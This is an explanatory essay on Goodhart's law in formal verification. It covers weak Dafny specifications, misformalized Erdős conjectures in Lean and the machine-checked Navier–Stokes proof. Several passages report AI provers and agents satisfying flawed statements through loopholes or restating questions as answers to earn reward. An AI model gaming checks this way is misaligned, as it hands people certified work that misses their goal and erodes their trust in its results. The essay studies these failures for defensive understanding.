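# Goodhart effects when tasks are reshaped to fit formal checkers

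## Checkers, specifications and Goodhart's law

A formal checker is a program or fixed procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work by a stated rule, without judging what the work is for. Mathematicians use checkers to confirm proofs, and software engineers use them to confirm that programs behave as described. Public bodies use fixed procedures to certify aircraft, calculate welfare benefits or count how many patients left an emergency department within a time limit. The *artifact* is the work submitted for checking, the *specification* states exactly what the checker requires of it, and a *certificate* is evidence, such as a machine-checked proof, that the artifact meets the specification.

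Hardly any tasks start out in a form that a checker accepts. Someone who wants a program that finds the largest number in a list, for example, has to restate that wish in terms a machine can decide. This restatement is *recasting*. The *intended goal* is whatever the people who commissioned the task wanted, written down or not, and after recasting the specification serves as a *formal proxy* for it. The proxy and the goal may agree closely, but they may also diverge because people or systems select for the proxy or work towards it. Such divergence is a *Goodhart effect*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The central question is whether recasting tends to replace the goal with whatever a checker can verify, so that an artifact passes the check without serving its purpose.

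### How a proof checker works

An ordinary mathematical proof persuades a trained reader, who fills in the small steps. A formal proof includes every step, and each line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. A program can therefore check each line mechanically, regardless of how anyone found the proof.

Lean, the system behind much recent machine-checked mathematics, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing machine-checked proofs. Theorem statements and proofs are expressions in the same formal language. A statement works like a type in programming and its proof like a value of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the value has the right type. Users seldom write these values, called proof terms, by hand. Instead, they use *tactics*, small programs that build the terms for them. Every term then goes to the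 kernel, which according to the Lean reference manual does nothing except check proof terms. Because of this check, a bug in a tactic cannot by itself cause an invalid proof to be accepted. A checker is *sound* if it accepts only proofs that follow from the axioms.

The kernel is a program and might contain an error. One remedy is to run a different checker over the same proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's original checker. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics.

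The Lean manual describes a series of increasingly strict ways to check a proof. The lightest is a pair of blue ticks in the editor. A further command lists the axioms on which a theorem depends, which exposes any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Another tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel. The strictest, called comparator, builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and confirms that the theorem it proves matches one the user wrote beforehand in a trusted file. The manual reserves comparator for high-risk settings, such as proof competitions with large rewards, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones.

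Each check removes something the user would otherwise have to take on trust, but none removes the assumption that the formal statement means what the user believes it means. Even comparator does not protect against a wrong statement in the trusted file. A formal statement that does not express the informal one it stands for is a *misformalization*. Proof checking cannot detect this error, because the proof of the wrong statement may be correct.

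### Preconditions, postconditions and the maximum of a list

The same limit is easier to see in a program a few lines long, written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. A programmer annotates each method (a procedure) with conditions. A *precondition*, marked `requires`, must hold before the method runs, and the caller is responsible for meeting it. A *postcondition*, marked `ensures`, must hold when the method returns, and is the responsibility of whoever writes the method. Dafny then tries to prove that the code meets its postconditions for every input the preconditions allow, whereas a test suite tries only some of those inputs. Dafny also checks for run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and in most cases proves that the program finishes. A rejection may mean that the code is wrong, or only that the prover failed to find a proof.

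Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, an audit of AI-written programs with Dafny certificates, illustrate the trouble with a textbook task: return the maximum of a list of numbers. In their example the postcondition asks only that the result be non-negative. Reduced to its essentials, the program looks like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
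{
  result := 0;
}
```

Given the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0, but the right answer is 7. Dafny correctly accepts the program anyway, because the postcondition requires a non-negative result and 0 satisfies that for every list. Dafny has verified only that the program meets the specification it came with, which here does not match the intended one.

A specification that fits the task takes a precondition and two postconditions:

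```
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> result >= nums[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |nums| && result == nums[k]
```

In words, the precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postconditions are that the result is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. For [5, 3, 7], the answer 0 fails the first postcondition, 100 satisfies the first but fails the second, and only 7 satisfies both. The original condition, that the result be non-negative, has another defect if the list may contain negative numbers. The maximum of [−2, −5] is −2, so Dafny would reject a correct program while accepting the one that always returns zero.

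A specification is *weak* if it also accepts artifacts that fail the intended goal. The beginner's guide to Dafny deliberately includes a weak specification for a method that should compute an absolute value. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero, which the body `y := 0` satisfies. The guide also shows how a programmer might notice the problem. When one method calls another, Dafny relies on the called method's postconditions and ignores its body. A programmer who asserts that the absolute value of 3 is 3 therefore gets an error, even with a correct body, because the postcondition allows other answers. Adding two postconditions, one for each sign of the input, fixes this, but the annotations then repeat the code almost line for line.

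The extreme case is a *vacuous specification*, one that almost anything satisfies, such as the condition `true`. Vacuity can also come from an impossible assumption. Tomb (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, gives the example of a search function that Dafny assumes is correct without proof. Its postcondition guarantees an index strictly between two bounds, but its precondition allows the bounds to be equal. No such index exists when they are equal, so a verifier that assumes the postcondition can derive any conclusion. Tomb observes that most existing techniques for detecting specification problems focus on vacuity. A search for vacuous conditions could well miss the maximum example, because "non-negative" does exclude some programs.

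### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A weak postcondition may just be a mistake. The literature on Goodhart's law is about what happens to an imperfect measure once somebody starts to act on it.

In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law, first offered at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later recollection, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line and recalled the observation that prompted it. Some weakening of the old statistical relationships was unsurprising after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of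 the early 1970s, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social statistics. The more heavily decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart's wording covers only the indicator becoming uninformative, while Campbell's also covers the activity behind it getting worse.

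Manheim and Garrabrant express the common core in simple notation. *G*(*s*) is the value of the true goal in a state *s*, and *M*(*s*) is the value of the proxy. A regulator who cannot observe *G* permits every state in which *M* is at least some threshold *c*. A pass-or-fail checker fits this scheme exactly, with *M* equal to 1 for artifacts that meet the specification and 0 for the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimization can destroy the agreement between *M* and *G*. The invented examples in the last column show that none of them requires the checker to err.

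| Variant | Mechanism | How it could arise with an error-free checker |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error | A team drafts many formal versions of a conjecture and keeps those that a prover can settle; accidentally easy versions are over-represented |
| Extremal | Selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Programmers who are trying to find a maximum usually write real maximum programs; an automatic search through short programs reaches "return 0" |
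| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal | Careful engineers write many postconditions and few bugs; a manager orders more postconditions and gets them without the care |
| Adversarial | Another party, with other goals, exploits the proxy | A contractor whose fee depends on a certificate writes the weakest postcondition the client will tolerate |

The regressional variant has the simplest mathematics. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, and both parts are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A state that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected goal value of only 2, because half of a high score is typically noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, treats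 it as the easiest of the four variants to handle, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the score. The two positions are compatible, since discounting corrects the estimate without improving the state selected. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between proxy and goal may hold over the familiar range and then change abruptly.

Goodhart's law works a little differently when a checker only passes or fails programs, because there are no high scores to chase. A program that returns 7 and a program that returns 0 get the same certificate if both meet the specification. Anyone who wants only the certificate therefore has a reason to look for whatever passes with the least effort. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each accepted program, can apply the same pressure many thousands of times.

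El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, hard optimization can become counter-productive. This suggests that, for a checker, how bad the worst passing artifacts are may matter more than the share of bad artifacts that pass.

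### Checked and unchecked work

A checker usually covers only part of a job, and the rest depends on the worker's conscience. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses how rewarding the measurable part affects the rest. It opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, and its formal example is a building contractor. The contractor can give attention to things the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, or to things the homeowner can't, such as care over detail. The contractor is content to work up to a certain total without extra pay, and an hour takes the same effort on either task. A job done with no attention to the unmeasured part is worth nothing to the homeowner.

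Suppose, for example, that the contractor has ten hours and that the value of the job is the square root of checked hours multiplied by unchecked hours.

| Checked hours | Unchecked hours | Value to the client | Pay at one unit per checked hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided, and so follows the client's wish for an even split. If the client adds a reward for checked hours, the contractor spends all ten hours on checked work, which makes the job worthless. Even a tiny reward has this effect, because the contractor has no other reason to prefer one split over another. A penalty for checked hours fails too, because the contractor then does no checked work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best linear contract in this setting is a fixed wage alone, even for a contractor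 who is indifferent to risk.

The result is extreme because the model's assumptions are extreme. Real contractors often take some pride in the parts of a job that nobody inspects, so the model predicts the direction of the distortion better than its size. It does show that a Goodhart effect requires neither fraud nor a faulty measure, since the checked hours in the last row were really worked and correctly counted. Fraud can also occur. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to pupils in 1989 to improve a performance rating. They also point to remedies. Manufacturers who pay by the piece frequently monitor quality carefully, and an employer can sometimes give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Both remedies cost money that the simple reward scheme appeared to save.

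### Misstatement, incentive and the case for recasting

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes, which excludes many similar-looking cases. If a programmer hastily specifies only that the output be non-negative, then writes a correct maximum program, the specification is weak, but nothing has exploited the weakness and the user gets the right answer. If the programmer instead misreads the task and honestly builds the wrong thing to match the wrong specification, the program doesn't serve the goal, but the cause is an ordinary misstatement rather than optimization. A Goodhart effect requires selection or incentive, as when a person or search procedure arrives at "return 0" because it passes.

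An innocent misstatement in a specification often goes unnoticed until selection pressure exposes it. Selection can also act earlier, on the specification itself, if a team picks the version of a problem that it knows how to certify. Distinguishing an innocent misstatement from an effect of selection afterwards takes evidence about how the artifact was produced. Goodhart's own comparison is a useful model because he had evidence that the relationships under pressure had failed worse than the others, rather than only that a relationship had failed.

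A reasonable opposing view is that recasting a task improves its goal. People who commission a task often do not know exactly what they want, and a formal language forces them to decide. The Dafny guide claims that annotations are shorter and more direct than code, and so easier to get right, and that writing them can deepen a programmer's understanding. One of its exercises gives a small example. A method takes two integers, *x* and *y*, and returns their sum as `more` and their difference as `less`. The obvious postcondition is that `less` is smaller than *x* and `more` is larger. Dafny rejects the program because this is false whenever *y* is zero or negative. The programmer had assumed without noticing that *y* was positive, and can fix the program by stating that assumption as a precondition. Specifying the maximum of a list similarly raises the question of what to return for an empty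 list, which the informal request left open.

Examples in a tool's own tutorial can't show how often this happens in practice, and by the guide's own account, Dafny's proof is only as good as the annotations. Still, the claim fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Their pessimistic result depends on checked and unchecked work competing for the same hours. In their model, if effort on one task makes the other easier, rewards for the measured task should be stronger, because the unmeasured one benefits too. The effect of a formal checker therefore depends largely on whether writing and meeting a specification helps people think about the purpose of the work or takes up the time they would have spent thinking about it. The answer is probably different for proving a theorem than for running a hospital.

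To judge whether a Goodhart effect occurred in a particular case, we need to know what the people who commissioned the task wanted and what the checker tested. It then matters which artifacts passed, how anyone discovered a gap between what was wanted and what was tested, and how much work the repair took.

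## Open mathematical problems restated in Lean

Mathematicians usually pose an open problem in a sentence or two of prose and leave the reader to supply the obvious conditions. A prover that works in Lean needs an exact theorem statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of such statements that Google DeepMind has kept since May 2025. It holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 problems that mathematicians have solved on paper. The remaining 2,994 are supporting statements, most of them small tests. Almost half of the collection comes from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

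Each open conjecture ends in the placeholder `sorry`, and a solver succeeds by replacing it with a proof that Lean accepts. Someone else wrote the statement beforehand, so the solver cannot tailor it. In 2026, formal proofs of existing entries confirmed the existence of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. OpenAI reused another entry for its Navier–Stokes proof. A checker with a statement fixed in advance suited these cases because mathematicians wanted to know whether an announced result was correct.

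### Why a statement without a proof is easy to get wrong

When someone formalizes a theorem together with its proof, a missing condition in the statement usually causes some step of the proof to fail. An open conjecture has no known proof, so Lean checks only that its statement is well formed.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, describe how attempting a proof can expose such a mistake. They used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into Lean. One of its rules permits a conclusion about everything from a conclusion about one thing, provided that thing is arbitrary. An agent left out this condition, which came at the very end of a long definition. Lean accepted the faulty rule, and earlier reviews missed the problem. Nobody looked again until agents had repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and even then the agents could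 not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to trace the failure to its source. Repeated failure is expected with an open conjecture, so it is much weaker evidence of a mistake in the formalization.

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels by where the error began. At the *translation* level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the person or program translating it makes a mistake. At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement is accurate but omits details that specialists take for granted. At the *source* level, the informal statement itself differs from what its author meant. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

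| Level | Type of error | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | Erdős Problem 944 asks whether certain graphs exist, but the Lean version fixed the set of vertices in advance |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | Misplaced brackets in Problem 1054 changed what a limit applied to |
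| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | A problem of Ben Green's was meant only for large numbers |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | Problem 918 lost the words "at most" between a 1968 paper and a 1969 one |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Problem 728 lacked an upper bound |

A misrepresentation gets the logic of the problem wrong, for instance by omitting a condition or using the wrong quantifier. A semantic error comes from overlooking how Lean represents things. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of *x*, and the coefficients beyond the degree are all zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the first version of the "odd coefficients" definition. The repair was to stop at the degree:

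```
before:  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
after:   ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Green's problem is a good example of an underspecified statement. The question is whether two fairly large sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N* must contain a pair, one number from each set, whose sum is composite. The Lean version required this for every *N*. If *N* is 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could therefore disprove the Lean statement in one line without resolving the intended problem.

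For a yes-or-no question, provers may try to prove the formal statement or its negation, so a formalization error that makes the statement false can create as easy a shortcut as one that makes it trivial.

Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 fixes, or 87 per cent. Most of the known errors therefore come from carelessness or unfamiliarity with Lean, rather than doubt about what mathematicians wanted. The true share of source errors may well be larger than these fixes suggest, because correcting one requires knowing what the question was for, while a Lean expert can correct a bad translation without knowing the field.

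### Erdős Problem 124

Problem 124 starts with a set of whole-number bases, each at least 3, and a list of all their powers. The sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over all bases *d* must be at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the list, using each entry at most once.

The difficulty depends on whether the list includes 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked the question for lists that start at a higher power, and also required that the bases have no common factor. In two problem collections published in 1997, Erdős asked it with the 1s included.

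When the 1s are included, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. If a list in increasing order starts with 1, and no later entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every whole number is a sum of distinct entries. For any later entry *x*, the powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), by the geometric series formula. Because of the condition on the bases, adding this over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, so *x* is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the criterion holds at each step. Without the 1s, the criterion fails because the list starts at 3.

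In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, on the Formal Conjectures version of the problem, and it proved the easy version. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, described the problem as one that Aristotle had proved "all by itself". Within an hour Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and advocate of formal proof, replied that someone who cared about Erdős's problems first had to confirm that the statement was right.

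A few hours later, Bloom called the result a correct proof of a problem that Erdős had asked "in at least one source", but said that it was the easier of two versions and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the version in the original paper. He judged the easier version about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He pointed out that although the problem had been open for thirty years, people had not necessarily spent those years trying to solve it. He himself had put it on his website and moved on.

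The mathematician Terence Tao blamed a technical flaw in the problem's description. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. Nobody noticed the omission until Alexeev used Aristotle to solve this "weaker version" within hours. The Lean statement Alexeev started from also initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures* Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it, so only Erdős's omission affected the result.

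The Lean proof is valid whichever version of the problem Erdős intended, but whether it served its purpose depends on what he meant in the 1997 collections, and he died in 1996. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and written it down wrongly, but called this "pure speculation". He also noted that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős did want an answer to the easy question, and Aristotle supplied one. In either case, the proof did not address the harder question.

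### Problems 728 and 978

Problem 728 had a clearer outcome. It comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. The question is how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. In the early Lean version, the question was whether, for all positive constants ε and *C*, some *a*, *b* and *n* satisfy this divisibility condition with *a* and *b* both greater than ε*n* and the gap greater than *C* log *n*.

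That version allows *a* and *b* to be far larger than *n*. With *n* = 1, *a* = 5 and *b* = 6, for example, 5! × 6! is 86,400, which divides 10! 42 times. The gap, *a* + *b* − *n*, is 10, while log 1 is zero, so the gap exceeds *C* log *n* for every *C*. The same construction works for any *a* with *b* = *a* + 1, so there is an example for every ε. The corrected Lean statement considers only small ε and adds an upper bound, requiring the gap to lie between *C* log *n* and *C*′ log *n* for any *C*′ larger than *C*. This excludes *n* = 1, where both bounds are zero.

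*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes what happened next. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording of the problem was vague at the time, and participants in its forum agreed that the proof was only a partial result and settled on the version they thought Erdős had intended. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of it. The final theorem states that there are infinitely many examples with the gap in the required range and with *a* and *b* both at most (1 − ε)*n*.

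People noticed the mismatch quickly and repaired it in two days, and the same systems then solved the harder problem. Tao described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. That qualification matters because the community decided exactly what the problem was after seeing an answer to another version of it. This can be risky if the people choosing the question have an interest in the answer, but here they made the question harder. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists Problem 728 among problems that were "open but minor" and were solved with known methods.

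Restating Problem 978 in Lean improved it before anyone had solved it. The problem originally asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* takes infinitely many values that are (*k* − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. Repeated attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed three more conditions: *k* must be greater than 3, *k* must not be a power of two, and no prime's (*k* − 2)th power may divide every value of *f*.

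Two of these are easy to understand. If *k* is 3, then *k* − 2 is 1, and only 1 and −1 have no prime factor. A cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often, so the answer is trivially no. If 8 divides every value of a polynomial of degree five, none of its values is cube-free. Specialists would exclude such cases without comment. The informal problem now states the conditions explicitly, which helps people who never use Lean. This is the strongest support in the collection for the view that a formal language helps people discover what they want to ask.

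### Unintended readings without a formal checker

The same kind of error occurs when no formal checker is involved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied a system built on Google's Gemini model to 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The system wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier that also worked in prose narrowed them down. Human experts graded 200 answers. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of those 63 were correct only on an unintended reading of the problem. The other 13 addressed the intended problem. Five of these 13 solutions seemed new, and the team found earlier solutions to the other eight problems in the literature.

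People did this grading without Lean. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), another discussion among Lean users, Barreto, a member of the team, said that he had pushed for automatic formalization. The team decided against it because verifying that the statements were right would have taken too much effort. Joseph Myers, another participant, thought that Lean could have helped to separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would have been less useful for deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

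The result suggests that formal recasting is not the only cause of the problem. Nearly four-fifths of the technically correct answers missed the point of the question, though nobody had translated it into Lean. Much of the ambiguity was already in the prose. Lean would have made each reading explicit, which might have helped the graders.

### Ways of finding flawed statements

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have people with both Lean and mathematical expertise review each contribution. They also encourage contributors to accompany every new definition with proofs of small facts that it should satisfy. The collection has 2,144 such tests and 608 further basic results about its definitions, together 36 per cent of all its statements. A test like this would have caught the error about odd coefficients, because the polynomial *x* + 1 should qualify, but an attempt to prove that it does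 would fail at the coefficient of *x*². Proved tests work best on definitions, and can't be used to detect that a correctly defined question differs from the one Erdős had in mind.

A second method uses the provers to check the statements. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and people inspect whatever it settles. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections "primarily" reveal misformalizations. In Problem 918, for example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution that helped expose the missing "at most". The maintainers therefore treat an automatic proof of an open conjecture as a reason to recheck the statement, and any flaw goes back to the contributors for correction.

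Provers find only the flaws that make a statement easy to settle. An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements, none of them open conjectures, gives a better idea of how common errors are. At least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, which would have given a prover credit for an easier theorem. Open conjectures may be worse, since they have no known proofs to test the statements against.

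Sometimes the people writing a proof notice the flaw. Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved Erdős Problem 707 and had ChatGPT write the formal proof, though neither knew Lean. They were relieved to find a statement of the problem in Formal Conjectures, because they then did not have to trust ChatGPT to formulate the theorem. Participants in *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025) discussed how that statement was also subtly wrong, because it mishandled a case where a number *v* is zero.

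The textbook project of Feng, Pu and colleagues faced a harder problem, because its agents wrote the statements as well as the proofs. The team catalogued 13 classes of loophole, all from work that agents committed and the team later had to revert. For each class, the catalogue describes how to recognize the loophole and how to repair it. In one class, an agent replaces a specific object with the claim that some suitable object exists, which is often much easier to prove. In another, the agent claims that something exists with a property that everything has. In a third, the statement omits a restriction that the proof needs, and is false for some of the objects the restriction would have excluded. In the last class, an agent makes the opposite error by adding a condition to rule out a counterexample, and so proves less than the textbook claims.

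Reviewers use the catalogue as a mandatory checklist. The pipeline also searches for counterexamples to each declaration before agents build on it, and the team counts a faithful statement as better progress than an unfaithful one, even if only the unfaithful one has been proved. Human experts spent about six person-months on the project and directly rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

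In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an easier way to check Lean statements of problems with a single correct answer. They leave a slot for the answer in the statement and try several values. If Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement must be wrong. In their example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. A faulty translation omits the 4 and requires only that the answer divide 12. Both 3 and 6 then have valid proofs, which reveals the error without anyone comparing the Lean statement with the original.

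The test flagged at least 6.1 per cent of the statements written by automatic translators of various sizes. For statements by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, it flagged 1.8 per cent of problems. These are minimum error rates because the test misses statements that admit exactly one wrong answer and flawed statements for which the prover fails to find a second proof. The method also doesn't help with most open conjectures, which require a proof rather than a number.

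### Do provers seek out flawed statements?

Flawed statements turn up often among automatic successes, and a simple explanation is that they are easier to settle, so provers need not target them. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 conjectures are accidentally easy because their formal statements are flawed, and that a prover makes the same attempt at all 1,000. If it settles 20 of the 30 and 10 of the other 970, two-thirds of its successes are flawed statements. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it arises because people select the successes for attention.

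Problems 124 and 728 fit this explanation better. For 124, Alexeev chose the statement Aristotle worked on, and Aristotle didn't use the accidental extra hypothesis. For 728, the systems proved the intended version as soon as Barreto asked for it. But two cases can't settle the question, and a system that answers in prose has more freedom to choose a convenient reading. The Gemini figures, 50 unintended readings to 13 intended ones, might reflect that freedom, or they might equally mean that the system usually attempted the intended problem and failed. Deciding between these would require knowing which reading each of the 137 flawed answers attempted.

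The Formal Conjectures figures don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Formal Conjectures sorts its 291 fixes by type of error, but it doesn't report how many came from provers or how many of the errors made a problem easier, and "primarily" is not a rate. A proper test would pair flawed statements with sound ones that are equally hard to prove and compare how much effort a prover spends on each. More effort on the flawed statements would be evidence that the prover seeks them out.

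Training can create a preference for flawed statements. Lin and colleagues give their prover a reward of 1 when one answer passes and 2 when at least two different answers pass. If a problem has a unique answer, two can pass only when its formal statement is flawed, so the prover can get a higher reward from a flawed statement than from a sound one. They chose this reward deliberately, to find errors, but they also describe an unwanted way to exploit the checker. Asked for all *x* with *x*² = 4, a prover can answer "the set of all *x* with *x*² = 4", which Lean accepts, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs can learn to do this. To prevent it, they let the prover propose new answers only when all the existing candidates are whole numbers or finite decimals, so it cannot restate the question as its answer.

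## The machine-checked Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. The formal statement was already in Formal Conjectures, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof, and Lean's acceptance establishes that the theorem is true. But people usually want more from a proof, such as for the written argument to be correct or to teach them something, and Lean checks neither. This differs from the Erdős problems, where most of the trouble lay in the statements.

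### What OpenAI proved

For a fluid of constant density the equations are

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f        ∇·u = 0
```

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, and the second is the condition that the parcel's volume stays constant. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time.

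In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The official description, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, but the solver may choose a smooth force as well as the starting flow. C is therefore not the exact opposite of A, because both would be true if flows always stayed smooth without an outside force but some smooth force could make one break down.

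OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. Allowing a force makes one part of the task easy, because a mathematician can put any incompressible flow and pressure into the first equation and define *f* as the remainder. Normally the remainder blows up along with the flow. In OpenAI's construction, the large terms cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth.

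OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

### The version without a force

A proof of blow-up without a force would also prove C, since the solver may choose a force of zero. The reverse does not hold, so OpenAI proved the weaker of the two results. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett described the proof as seemingly eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. OpenAI said it did not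 intend to claim the prize.

This looks a little like Erdős Problem 124, where a correct proof also left a harder question open. But Erdős omitted a hypothesis, perhaps by accident, whereas the Clay description explicitly allows a force. Any gap is between the official wording and what many mathematicians hoped to find out, and it existed long before anyone wrote the problem in Lean.

Selection may still have played a part, because a search that covers all four statements will tend to return whichever is easiest to prove. But human specialists were also working on blow-up with a force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already proved it for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, when OpenAI contacted them. By then OpenAI's agents had proved the Euler result without a force, so they were not simply retreating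 to forced problems.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper arguing that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up without any force. Faisal reported the next day that they had not released the numerical calculation the argument depends on. At that point outsiders could check every step of the machine-checked proof, but not the proof of the unforced result, which many of them cared about more.

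### A wrong proof that became a correct one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* why Lean had not checked the arguments in OpenAI's papers. A reader could easily conclude that it had, because OpenAI described its Lean repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" those papers.

They distinguish two tasks that are both called *autoformalization*, the machine translation of mathematics into a formal language. In the first, somebody has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the machine uses a written proof as a guide to finding a formal one. It succeeds when Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms. The second is to translate a whole text so that every definition, theorem and proof keeps its meaning. Only this faithful translation can show that the written argument is right.

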